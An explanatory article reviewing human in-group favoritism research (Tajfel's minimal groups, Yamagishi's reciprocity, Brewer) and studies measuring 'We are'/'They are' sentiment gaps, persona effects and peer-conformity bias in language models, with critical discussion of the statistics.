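# In-group favoritism and social identity bias in language models

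## Group favoritism in people and the training of language models

In-group favoritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group (the in-group) better than members of other groups (out-groups). The groups can be nations, football clubs, or groups that an experimenter has just invented. More recently, researchers have looked for the same tendency in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write by predicting text one piece at a time. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models and found that most wrote more warmly after the words "We are" than after "They are". Other researchers have tested models with a kind of experiment that psychologists first ran on schoolboys.

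Such results have at least three possible explanations. The models may have absorbed group bias from human text, they may be following the roles and norms set by a prompt, or they may be starting to treat AI systems as their own group. All three explanations draw on social psychology and depend on how developers train models.

### The minimal-group experiments

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif traced group hostility to competition for scarce resources. In his holiday-camp studies, as Tajfel and Turner recount in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), friendships between boys broke up easily once the boys were on opposing sides. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, asked how groups treat each other when they have nothing to compete over. He described his first experiments in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), and Tajfel, Billig and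 colleagues published a fuller series in 1971. The design removes the usual explanations for favoritism, which JoVE's laboratory guide *Creating the Minimal Group Paradigm* lists as monetary self-interest and a history of conflict. Any remaining favoritism should come from the division into groups.

According to Psychology Rocks' teaching page *Tajfel et al (1970): Minimal Groups Experiment*, the participants were 64 British schoolboys aged 14 and 15 who thought they had joined a study of vision. They estimated the number of dots on a screen, and the experimenter then told each boy that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", but assigned these labels at random. In another version, which researchers still use, participants say whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky and join a group named after the painter.

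Each boy then divided points, which he knew would turn into money, between two other boys. Sometimes both recipients came from his own group, sometimes both from the other group, and sometimes one from each, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning describes; he never gave points to himself. He knew the recipients only by code number and group. His options came as a payoff matrix, a row of boxes with two numbers in each, one number per recipient, and he had to pick one box. The numbers pull different motives apart. Suppose that the boxes in one matrix run from left to right like this:

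| Box | In-group member gets | Out-group member gets | Who would pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 7 | 1 | Someone who wants the in-group as far ahead as possible ("maximum difference") |
| Middle | 13 | 13 | Someone who wants a fair split |
| Right end | 19 | 25 | Someone who wants the most for the in-group, or the most for both boys together |

A boy who picks the left end costs his own side 12 points, and all he gets for them is a lead of 6.

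Participants reliably favored their own group. Fairness also influenced their choices, but Tajfel and Turner report a good deal of evidence that, when people favored their group, they cared more about maximizing its lead over the other group than about its absolute profit. Participants also strayed further from the box that paid the pair most when both recipients belonged to the out-group, although generosity there would have cost the in-group nothing. In a 1973 experiment, Billig and Tajfel told participants that the sorting was random, and the favoritism persisted, so participants were not just rewarding people they thought were like themselves.

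Critics objected that an experimenter who gives people nothing to go on except group labels is hinting that they should use the labels. Tajfel and Turner answered that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the proper way to behave, and that the tiny minority who had guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. Tajfel added that the objection does not explain why such a hint would prompt rivalry, when it could just as well have prompted a fair split or a joint effort to extract the most money from the experimenter. This is a good reply, but rivalry could still be a learned norm that the word "group" brings to mind. Tajfel himself wrote that competition between groups is easy to trigger "at least in our culture". The possibility of a learned norm is hard to dismiss for language models, which are trained on that culture's text.

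How widely the effect holds among people is also an open question. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real-and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to test for the effect in more than 50 nations, with more than 200 participants in each.

### Identity or reciprocity

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory on these results. They define social identity as the parts of a person's self-image that come from the social categories the person feels part of. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, that membership of a group carries good or bad associations, and that people judge their group by comparing it with others. It follows that people will try to see their group come out ahead on any available scale. The only scale in the matrices was money, so people treated the points as a score and would accept less money for their own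 group to get a lead over the other.

Hornsey (2008) finds it paradoxical that a theory known for its attention to social context grew out of experiments that removed that context. The theory does, however, expect favoritism only when people see the group as part of who they are, not just when others class them as a group. The situation must also invite comparison, and the out-group must be one worth comparing with. Turner found some sign of such attachment even in minimal groups. When participants divided money between themselves and one other person, they kept relatively less if that person belonged to their own group.

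A rival explanation is that participants were trying to increase their own pay. No boy could reward himself, but the other boys' choices decided what he earned. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, argued that participants favored their group as if its members would favor them in return, although this strategy could not actually work. In follow-up experiments, participants showed favoritism when their rewards depended on other people's decisions, but not otherwise.

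Toshio Yamagishi developed this idea into the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity. He proposed that people, by default, expect a favor to one group member to be returned later by another, and that generosity inside the group earns a good reputation. The theory predicts that favoritism should disappear when the partner does not know that the two players share a group, because such a partner has no reason to return the favor.

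Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, tested the prediction on 133 students in same-sex sessions. In each round, two students each received 100 yen and decided how much to give the other, and the experimenter doubled whatever they gave. When both players knew each other's group, men gave in-group partners about 14 yen more than they gave partners whose group they didn't know, and women gave about 10 yen more. Out-group partners got roughly what unknown partners got. When only the giver knew the groups, women treated in-group and out-group partners the same, as the theory predicts, but men still favored the in-group, which it does not predict. Yamagishi and Mifune had expected this in all-male groups and attributed it to a psychology of male coalitions.

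The broadest evidence comes from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis in which Daniel Balliet and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments. They found that people cooperate more with in-group than with out-group members (*d* = 0.32). The difference, which the researchers called small to medium, is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary. The effect was larger (0.42) in games where each player's result depends on the other player, and smaller (0.19) in games without such dependence, like the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other receives it.

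Most of this evidence favors Yamagishi. Favoritism is strongest where people can expect something back, and Balliet and colleagues also found it stronger when both sides knew each other's group membership. But there is still an effect of 0.19 where people can't expect anything back. A defender of social identity theory can attribute that effect to group identity, and Yamagishi can reply that people favor their group out of habit even when they gain nothing, though this reply makes his theory harder to refute. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found that concern for reputation raised cooperation with the out-group as well as the in-group, so the reciprocity may be less bounded by group than the theory's name suggests.

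The question is still open. Imagawa et al. (2026) had 287 online participants play a stag hunt, a game in which two players earn 200 yen each if both cooperate. A player who cooperates alone gets nothing, and a player who doesn't cooperate gets 100 yen whatever the other does. About 78% cooperated with an in-group partner, 71% with a partner of unknown group and 66% with an out-group partner. Their predictions of whether the partner would cooperate followed a similar pattern (81%, 71% and 67%). This fits the reciprocity account, although participants stated their expectations only after choosing and may have adjusted them to match. The low cooperation rate with out-group partners fits neither theory well, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be due to chance.

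### Warmth toward "us" and hostility toward "them"

That low figure surprised them because most experiments find that people are generous to their own side without being harsh to the other. *The Psychology of Prejudice* (Brewer, 1999) centers on this distinction. Scholars in an older tradition, going back to the sociologist William Graham Sumner in 1906, held that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders grow together. Brewer agreed instead with Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1954 that attachment to one's own group comes first and can go with almost any attitude toward others, from mild liking to hatred.

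Brewer's best evidence is a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she carried out with Donald Campbell. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as trustworthiness and honesty, but how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with how much social distance it kept from outsiders. Brewer also cites minimal-group experiments in which favoritism nearly vanished when people had to hand out penalties instead of rewards. Tajfel's 1971 results don't fit that pattern, since his boys favored their own group when dividing penalties as well as rewards. Yamagishi and Mifune's results, however, support her view. If love of the in-group entailed hatred of the out-group, students who gave more to their own group should have given less to the other. Instead, the two amounts were positively correlated for women in both conditions and for men in one, with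 a correlation near zero for men in the other.

Brewer describes how warmth toward one's own group can turn into hostility toward others, most clearly under threat. Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict, but identification was unrelated to their attitudes toward English-speaking whites. Moral certainty can also lead to hostility, once a group treats its own rules as binding on everyone and starts to despise those who break them. Brewer suspects that a shared goal can increase hostility too, because it forces people to rely on outsiders they have no reason to trust.

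The sentence tests for language models use two scores that partly resemble her distinction. In-group solidarity means that "We are" sentences have higher odds of being positive than "They are" sentences. Out-group hostility means that "They are" sentences have higher odds of being negative than "We are" sentences. Both scores compare "we" directly with "they", with no counterpart to Yamagishi's partner of unknown group. A high hostility score can therefore come from unusually many negative sentences about "them" or unusually few about "us".

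### How a language model learns from text

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, the model receives a very large body of text, mostly web pages, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, 124 million of them in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 175 billion in GPT-3) so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the quantity

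$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it in light of everything before it. A model with this training alone is a base model. Given "We are", it continues the sentence.

This is enough for a model to pick up attitudes from its training text. Suppose that 45 of every 100 training sentences that open with "We are" continue pleasantly, against 30 of every 100 that open with "They are". The sum above is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the real proportions, so a well-trained model will continue the two openings pleasantly about 45% and 30% of the time. A researcher who samples its sentences will then find in-group solidarity, even though the model belongs to no group. Some of the writers may have had no tribal feelings either, since a company's web page that begins "We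 are" is usually selling something. Hu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in human-written web text. In the formula, each prediction also depends on the text before it, so the likely continuation after a partisan speech differs from the one after a product brochure. A single training objective thus gives a model both average attitudes and a tendency to match the voice of the context.

The idea that attitudes can be recovered from word patterns is older than chatbots. Word embeddings, an earlier technique, represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues showed that embeddings trained on a large web corpus reproduce human-like social biases. Their work established that a program can pick up such associations from the statistics of ordinary writing, without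 anyone adding them deliberately.

A base model is awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good answers. They then add preference tuning, in which human or AI raters judge the model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Nearly all commercial chatbots go through both stages, and either could change how a model writes about groups. If raters mark down insults, the model produces fewer of them, but it remains unclear whether the association behind the insults has weakened or just no longer appears in the outputs.

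### How to read an odds ratio

Hu and colleagues report that an in-group sentence was "93% more likely" to be positive than an out-group sentence. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.93, so it means 93% higher odds, which is easy to misread as a 93% higher probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one set by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

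Suppose that 30% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.93 gives odds of about 0.83 for the "We are" sentences, which is a probability of 0.83 / (1 + 0.83), or about 45%. A 93% increase in the odds therefore raises the share of positive sentences by 15 percentage points, or about half of its original value.

Researchers use odds ratios because they come straight out of logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

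$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Ingroup} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Variety} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{Length}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a sentence is positive, and Ingroup is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. The last two terms adjust for how varied the wording is and for sentence length. The odds ratio is $e^{\beta_1}$, so an odds ratio of 1.93 corresponds to a $\beta_1$ of about 0.66.

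The same odds ratio can correspond to a small or large difference in percentage points, depending on the share of "They are" sentences that are positive. If that share were 5%, a ratio of 1.93 would imply that about 9% of "We are" sentences were positive, compared with about 74% if it were 60%. Without that share, the ratio shows the direction of a model's bias but not how many more positive sentences a reader would see.

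## The view that models absorb group bias from human text

The simplest explanation of the "We are" result is that models imitate their training text, in which people write more warmly about "us" than about "them". In *Are AI models as divided as we are?*, a plain-language account of the 77-model study they led, Hu and Kyrychenko (2024) write that AI "can inherit our social biases" but doesn't have to. Savcisens (2025) takes the same view in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary in the journal that published the study, and adds that models are trained without regard to whether the text is true.

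If this view is right, a base model should show the gap without further training, and the gap should be about as wide as the one in human text. The gap should also change when the training text changes. Hu and colleagues tested the first two predictions in Study 1. In Study 2, they trained models on partisan tweets, which widened the gap. In Study 3, they looked for the gap in real conversations.

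### The sentence test

The 77 models range from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) and include open models such as Llama 2 and Gemma. Developers have since replaced them, so the results don't describe current chatbots.

For 56 of the models, most of them base models, the whole prompt was "We are" or "They are". Each model generated up to 50 more tokens, normally sampling each one according to its probability after excluding the least likely tokens, which together held about 5% of the probability.

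Chat models handle a prompt as short as "We are" badly. GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. When the researchers asked chat models to finish the sentence, the models produced near-copies of a few lines, such as "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way". The researchers therefore showed the chat models a random sentence from C4, a large collection of web pages, and then asked for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". The gaps were smaller with this prompt, and GPT-4's was close to zero.

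The researchers discarded any sentence with fewer than five words or ten characters, and any that repeated a run of five words from another. They continued until they had at least 1,000 sentences per pronoun for each model. The filter generally removed 40% to 70% of the raw output, including a larger share of the "We are" sentences. In their supplement, Hu and colleagues report that most models given the bare prompt kept 30–40% of their "We are" sentences and 40–50% of their "They are" sentences. Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct, a tuned model, kept 8% and 41%. Models evidently repeat themselves more when they write as "we". If the repeated lines were mostly stock positive statements, like the one about tackling challenges, the gap between the two pronouns was wider in the raw output than in the published results.

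A second program then sorted the remaining sentences into positive, neutral and negative. It was a version of RoBERTa, an earlier language model, trained on tweets and then on examples of sentiment. It measures only tone. For example, it gave a negative rating to a sentence from BLOOM that begins with "We are" and apologizes to a customer for an inconvenience. Such an apology lowers a model's hostility score because it counts as a negative sentence about "us".

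Finally, the researchers fitted the logistic regression described above twice per model, once for positive sentences (solidarity) and once for negative ones (hostility). This made 112 regressions across the 56 models, and chance alone would produce a few "significant" results among them at the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers therefore divided the threshold by 112 and counted only results with a *p*-value below 0.0004.

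### What the 56 models wrote

Of the 56 models, 52 showed in-group solidarity and 50 showed out-group hostility. Most of the exceptions were instruction-tuned. Among the base models, only the smallest Cerebras-GPT did not show solidarity and only the smallest BLOOM did not show hostility, so the first prediction holds up well. The 93% figure for solidarity comes from pooling all 56 models, and Hu and colleagues' corresponding figure for hostility is 115%.

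The shares of sentences behind these figures are in Hu and colleagues' supplement, and they make the result look milder:

| | "We are": positive | "We are": negative | "They are": positive | "They are": negative | Solidarity (odds ratio) | Hostility (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | 48% | 12% | 32% | 22% | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| LLaMA-13B | 66% | 2% | 44% | 14% | 2.34 | 7.90 |
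| OPT-66B | 38% | 22% | 25% | 36% | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 38% | 2% | 35% | 13% | 0.94 | 8.66 |

Overall, "They are" sentences were more often positive than negative, and almost half were neutral. The same was true of 38 of the 56 models individually. The test usually found less praise and more criticism for "them" than for "us", and "hostility" is a strong word for that.

The hostility score can also be misleading as a ranking of which models are most abusive toward outsiders. OPT-66B wrote negative sentences about "them" two and a half times as often as LLaMA-13B, but its score is only a quarter as high because it was often negative about "us" as well. LLaMA-13B was negative about "us" in only 20 sentences out of 1,000.

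The bottom row shows that solidarity and hostility can occur without each other in models, as Brewer found in people. Gemma-7B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, praised "us" and "them" about equally often but criticized "them" about eight times as often as "us".

Across the 13 model families that came in several sizes, Hu and colleagues found that larger models showed no more solidarity and only very slightly more hostility. Even Pythia-70M, which has little more than half as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, had odds ratios of 2.03 for solidarity and 2.85 for hostility. This fits the absorption view, because a model needs very little capacity to learn that cheerful words tend to follow "We are", and it would be surprising if such a small model identified with a group.

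### Comparison with human text

The second prediction concerns the size of the gap. To measure it in human writing, Hu and colleagues collected "We are" and "They are" sentences from four large training datasets: C4, The Pile, OpenWebText and OLM, a set of web pages from late 2022. They applied the same filter, classifier and regressions, with 2,000 sentences per pronoun from each source. In the pooled human text, "We are" sentences had 68% higher odds of being positive, and "They are" sentences had 70% higher odds of being negative.

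According to the supplement, the figure for solidarity ranged across the sources from 36% in OLM to 97% in The Pile, and the figure for hostility ranged from 43% in The Pile to 121% in C4. The level of human bias therefore depends on the collection of text, so there is no single level for a model to match.

Hu and colleagues compared each of the 56 models with the human average. They found no statistically significant difference for 44 models on solidarity and 42 on hostility, and they describe these models as statistically the same as the human average. That slightly overstates the similarity, because a test with 2,000 sentences per model can easily miss a moderate difference. A regression in the supplement that pooled all the models did find a difference, with human odds ratios about 13% lower than the models' for solidarity and 21% lower for hostility. In their plain-language account,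 Hu and Kyrychenko give the base models' figure as about 70%, but that is the result for human text, and the models' result was higher.

Comparing models with the text they learned from gives a fairer test. OpenWebText is a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and the developers of Pythia trained it on The Pile. The odds ratios in Hu and colleagues' supplement allow both comparisons:

| | Solidarity (odds ratio) | Hostility (odds ratio) |
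|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Four GPT-2 models | 2.16 to 2.53 | 1.80 to 2.45 |
| The Pile | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Eight Pythia models | 1.88 to 2.40 | 1.79 to 2.85 |

Pythia scored close to its training text on solidarity. Every GPT-2 and Pythia model scored higher than its training text on hostility, though for some the difference is within the statistical error.

The absorption view can explain the excess in two ways, though both are guesses. A bare "We are" puts the model at the beginning of a document, while the human sentences could come from anywhere in one, and openings may have a different tone from middles. The sampling method also leaves out unlikely continuations, which could make the typical tone of each pronoun more pronounced. The comparison does support a looser version of the second prediction, that the models' gap has the same direction and roughly the same size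 as the gap in their training text.

### Real conversations

Few people prompt a chatbot with just "We are", so for Study 3 Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of real conversations. WildChat holds over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models. The researchers extracted the sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", 20,754 by models and 4,641 by users, and analyzed them as before.

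| | "We are": higher odds of being positive | "They are": higher odds of being negative |
|---|---|---|
| Models in conversation | 80% | 57% |
| Users in conversation | 86% | 158% |
| Models given the bare prompt | 93% | 115% |
| Human web text | 68% | 70% |

Hu and Kyrychenko conclude that users showed more bias than the chatbots they were talking to. This is clearly true of hostility, but users and chatbots were nearly equal on solidarity. The conclusion may also not hold in other languages. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) analyzes Chinese-language conversations in which users showed almost no gap and the models' replies showed a larger one.

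Hu and colleagues also argue that Study 3 supports the validity of their test, since models showed similar levels of bias in conversation and in the laboratory. The study does show that the gap is not limited to two-word prompts. But what a model writes in a conversation depends on what the user asks for. Someone who asks for a letter to customers will get "We are pleased to inform you", and someone who asks for an angry speech by a fictional general will get insults for the enemy. The models' 57% therefore reflects both their own tendencies and their users' requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that biased messages from users may have influenced the replies, and add that the people in these collections may not be representative.

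### Repeating the test on newer models

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same two openings to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Grok-3.0, Gemma-2.0 and Llama-3.1. They kept the target of 2,000 sentences per model but changed the scoring. GPT-4.1 rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for favoritism toward the in-group or hostility toward the out-group. A model's solidarity score is the average rating of its "We are" sentences, and its hostility score is the average for its "They are" sentences.

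| Model | Solidarity (0–100) | Hostility (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.8 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok-3.0 | 69.6 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-2.0 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 |

Prama and colleagues conclude that all five models show solidarity and that all except DeepSeek-3.1 show hostility. The scores do not support this exception, because DeepSeek-3.1's hostility score is practically the same as Grok-3.0's and well above GPT-4.1's.

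A bigger problem is that this scale has no value that indicates an absence of bias, as an odds ratio of 1 does, and the researchers did not rate human sentences from the web for comparison. GPT-4.1's ratings also differed from human ratings by an average of 12.6 points, more than many of the differences between models. GPT-4.1 rated its own sentences too, and they received the highest solidarity score.

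In the same study, the researchers also used a simpler measure that avoids the AI judge. They looked up the words in LabMT, a dictionary that rates English words for happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. "They are" sentences averaged 0.47 points lower than "We are" sentences. This is better evidence that the gap persisted into 2025 models, although word ratings don't show whom a sentence is about.

Prama and colleagues also tested OLMoE, a small open model, which scored only 20.0 for solidarity and 12.7 for hostility. They attribute the low scores to its training data, which they describe as factual text without social media. If they are right, the result is good evidence that models absorb group bias from human text. But most of the other models are far larger and differ from OLMoE in many other ways. OLMoE's training data also includes a general collection of web pages, the kind of text in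 which Hu and colleagues found the gap.

The group's next paper, *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), returned to older base models, studying Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two sizes of GPT-2. Nobody seems to have published results of the pronoun test on the leading models of 2026.

### Who "they" are

All of these studies treat "we" as standing for an in-group and "they" for an out-group, but the words often have other uses. On a shoe shop's website, "They are waterproof" is about boots. Companies also often use "We are" to promote what they sell. The gap could therefore reflect differences between kinds of writing more than feelings about groups.

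Some of the evidence supports this suspicion. Hu and colleagues sorted the models' sentences into 60 topics, using a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. The topics of "We are" sentences differed significantly from those of "They are" sentences. Prama and colleagues looked for the words closest in meaning to "they" in sentences that models wrote without a persona. They found "lovely", "gorgeous", "multicolored", "shiny" and "bobbing", which fit objects better than a rival group. In sentences from models they had retrained to reduce the bias, words such as "family-owned" and "services" occurred only in the "We are" sentences.

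Hu and colleagues ran several checks, some more relevant to this problem than others. They repeated the analysis with ten other sentiment classifiers and found broad agreement. This rules out a quirk of RoBERTa but does not resolve the boots example, because any classifier would rate a cheerful company website as positive.

Hu and colleagues' topic control comes closer. For the 51 models whose sentences they had collected by September 2023, they added each sentence's topic to the regressions to compare "We are" and "They are" sentences on the same subject. With this control, the number of models showing solidarity fell from 48 to 44, and the number showing hostility fell from 45 to 37. They conclude that the effects remain largely the same, which is fair for solidarity, but hostility depends more on the subject matter. In Llama 2-7B, for instance, the odds ratio for hostility fell from 3.87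 to 2.36.

The control may remove too little or too much. A company's description of its product and a customer's complaint about it may share a topic, so some of the difference in genre remains. But if a model brings up crime whenever it writes about "them", that choice of topic is arguably hostile, and the control would hide it.

In a third check, Hu and colleagues varied the wording, using pairs such as "We often" and "They often", "Our way is" and "Their way is", and "We believe" and "They believe", and report similar results. The last pair is the most useful because "they" can't refer to objects such as boots. But the researchers ran this check in Study 2, on partisan tweets, where "they" are usually political opponents anyway, so it is weaker evidence about a model trained on general web text.

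They also tested prompts that named the group, such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", so that both sentences were about the same people and "they" could not be taken to mean products. They did the same for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students, and the odds ratios were in line with those from the prompts that named no group. This is the right design for the problem, but they applied it to only one model, the smallest GPT-2.

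In 2026, Prama and colleagues extended this design to larger models. They wrote pairs of prompts for 165 identities, including professions, religions and political positions. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the group was "we" or "they". For each of four models, they sampled 75 pairs, had the model write 30 tokens per prompt, and scored the results with the happiness dictionary. The "we" prompts produced higher scores in all four models. The gap was 0.057 to 0.059 for three of them, or about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual scores, and 0.108 for Llama-2 7B, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

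Part of the gap remains even when "we" and "they" refer to the same people, so advertising cannot explain all of it. The speaker still differs, because a nurse describes nurses as "we" and someone else describes them as "they". People tend to speak better of groups they belong to, which is roughly what in-group favoritism in language means. A model that reproduces this habit has learned something about groups, even if it has also learned how companies advertise.

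The genre problem also weakens the absorption view less than it first seems to. The human text contains the same company websites and mentions of boots, so they contribute to the human baseline as well as to the models' scores. If most of the gap turned out to be genre, models would still have learned it from human text, but it would be wrong to call all of it group bias.

Hu and colleagues also found that context affects these scores. When they placed the sentence-completion request after a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, some base models showed less solidarity than with the bare prompt, but all of them showed hostility that clearly exceeded their solidarity. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sample conversations themselves contained negative attitudes toward outsiders. If so, the models were continuing the tone of the preceding text, as next-token predictors should,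 and the score from a bare prompt is only one of many that the same model could produce.

### What the gap can show about a model

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives a simplified view of a complex phenomenon and is not a tool for deciding whether a particular sentence is hostile. They tested only English, and their prompts elicit single sentences rather than back-and-forth conversation. Prama and colleagues use "bias" to mean text that readers would take as a sign of group bias if a person had written it. They leave open whether models have anything else that accompanies such bias in people.

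The 2026 paper looked for the source of the gap inside the models. It estimates how much each connection between two components affects the sentiment of a model's next word. The researchers ranked the connections separately for positive "we" prompts and negative "they" prompts, then compared the top 300 in each ranking. The overlap was 76% in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama-3 8B, so solidarity and hostility seem to depend on partly different connections in the latter model. This is a second sign, after Gemma-7B-IT's scores, that the two are distinct.

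Prama and colleagues then disrupted the top 1% of connections by feeding them signals from an altered prompt. In Llama-3 8B this lowered the bias score by 36%, compared with 10% when they disrupted the same number of random connections. It also made the model worse at ordinary language tasks. They conclude that the bias shares its pathways with general language ability, as one would expect if a model learns both from the same text in the same training. But disrupting random connections also harmed the models' language, which weakens this evidence. Prama and colleagues say their results do not imply that models have social identities.

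Study 1 compares finished models with human text and finds similar gaps, but it does not test whether changing the training text changes the models. Savcisens is therefore right to say only that the prejudices are "likely captured" from the training data. The result still makes absorption the default explanation, because the mechanism is known to exist and would produce roughly what the researchers found.

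Other tests do not use the pronouns. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, gave models a short description of something that had happened to a person and asked how intensely the person had felt a particular emotion. They assigned group identities to both the person and the model. The models predicted stronger emotions when the two identities matched, whether the groups were racial or ethnic, national, or religious. The effect was strongest in Llama-3.1-8B.

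Text from company websites or about boots can't explain this result, because every description is about a person and the model has to give a number. The result also resembles a finding that people are more motivated to empathize with members of their own group, and a model could have absorbed that pattern from human text. But the models in this experiment had a group only because the prompt gave them one, so they may have been simulating how a member of that group would respond.

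## The view that models follow the roles and group norms they are shown

In the empathy experiment by Hou and colleagues, the prompt assigned each model to a group. A second explanation of group bias, based on that fact, is that a model has no lasting attachment to any group. On this view, the model plays the role in its prompt and, if the prompt also shows how a group behaves, continues that behavior. Changing the role should then redirect the favoritism, and showing different behavior should reduce it or even turn it against the model's own group.

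### Assigned identities

An early test used American party politics. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, asked GPT-4o and three other models of that time how far they agreed with twelve political statements. Six express Republican values, for instance that abortion should be illegal unless the woman's life is at risk. The other six express Democratic values, for instance that corporations need environmental regulation. The models answered each statement 100 times on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They did this first without an identity and then as a Republican or a Democrat, with a sentence about the party's view of government. GPT-4o's average answers were:

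| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

The Republican identity moved GPT-4o 2.43 points toward the Republican statements and 2.97 points away from the Democratic ones. The Democratic identity had a smaller effect, partly because the model's answers were already near the end of the scale. Most of the effect came from the party's name. "You are a Republican" alone produced shifts of 2.59 and 3.24 points, while the sentence about government without the party's name produced shifts of only 0.47 and 0.87.

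Dong and colleagues call the shift away from the other party's statements "outgroup bias" and stress that it is as strong as the in-group effect. But a Republican who rejects Democratic policies doesn't necessarily dislike Democrats, and an actor playing a Republican would give the same answers. In one sample, GPT-4o in the Republican role began its explanation with "Many Republicans hold the view that", as an outsider describing the party would.

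Their gender test comes closer to measuring attitudes toward a group, because its statements are hostile claims about men or women, such as that women are too easily offended. When asked to suppose it was a man, GPT-4o rejected the claims about men more firmly (from −1.06 to −1.80) and the claims about women less firmly (from −2.58 to −2.08). When asked to suppose it was a woman, it rejected the claims about men less firmly (−0.54), but it also rejected the claims about women slightly less firmly (−2.43). Three of the four shifts favored the assigned group, and on average the model still disagreed with the hostile claims in every role.

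GPT-4o did have political leanings of its own. When a prompt assigned it both parties at once, its answers returned most of the way to the baseline (−1.56 on the Republican statements and +2.03 on the Democratic ones). Proponents of the role view can therefore argue that models' group loyalties come from the prompt, but not that models have no standing opinions.

### Siding with a similar agent against the facts

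Political opinions have no correct answers, so a model makes no mistake by adopting the ones that fit its role. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used questions that do have correct answers. In one sample prompt, the model is given the role of a 35-year-old software engineer. A 34-year-old data scientist believes the capital of France is London, and a 28-year-old artist believes it is Paris. The model must choose an answer without explaining it.

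The data scientist counts as part of the in-group because that persona resembles the model's own. For each persona, the researchers generated six others, ranging from "completely unrelated" to "almost same", and treated the three most similar as the in-group and the other three as the out-group. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on several sets of reasoning and knowledge questions.

In the first test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. The researchers took the questions that the model had answered correctly on its own and counted how often it switched to each peer's answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o switched to the in-group peer's answer 4.3 percentage points more often than to the other peer's when the two were about equally similar to it, and 20.8 points more often when one was nearly identical to it and the other completely unrelated. For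 Qwen3-8B, the difference rose from 0 to 35.5 points.

In another test one of the peers was right. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was:

| Who gave the right answer | Peers about equally similar | Peers as different as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| Out-group peer | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| In-group peer | 72.9% | 87.0% |

In the right-hand column, a correct in-group peer raised accuracy by 34 points and a correct out-group peer by only 5. Lei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignore correct answers from the out-group. This conclusion is too general, because in the left-hand column the out-group peer helped almost as much as the in-group peer.

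The models were also easy to mislead regardless of which group the speaker belonged to. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time when the peer was in-group and 30.8% of the time when the peer was out-group, a difference of 7.5 points.

It is also unclear whether this bias is loyalty. A software engineer has some reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question. Random pairing should even out differences in expertise over many questions, but a model playing someone who "values logical reasoning" may still find people with the same values more credible. Across 57 exam subjects, the bias tended to be stronger where the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70). Lei and colleagues take this to mean that models rely on identity when a task is hard. The model could equally be using similarity as a tie-breaker when it has little other information.

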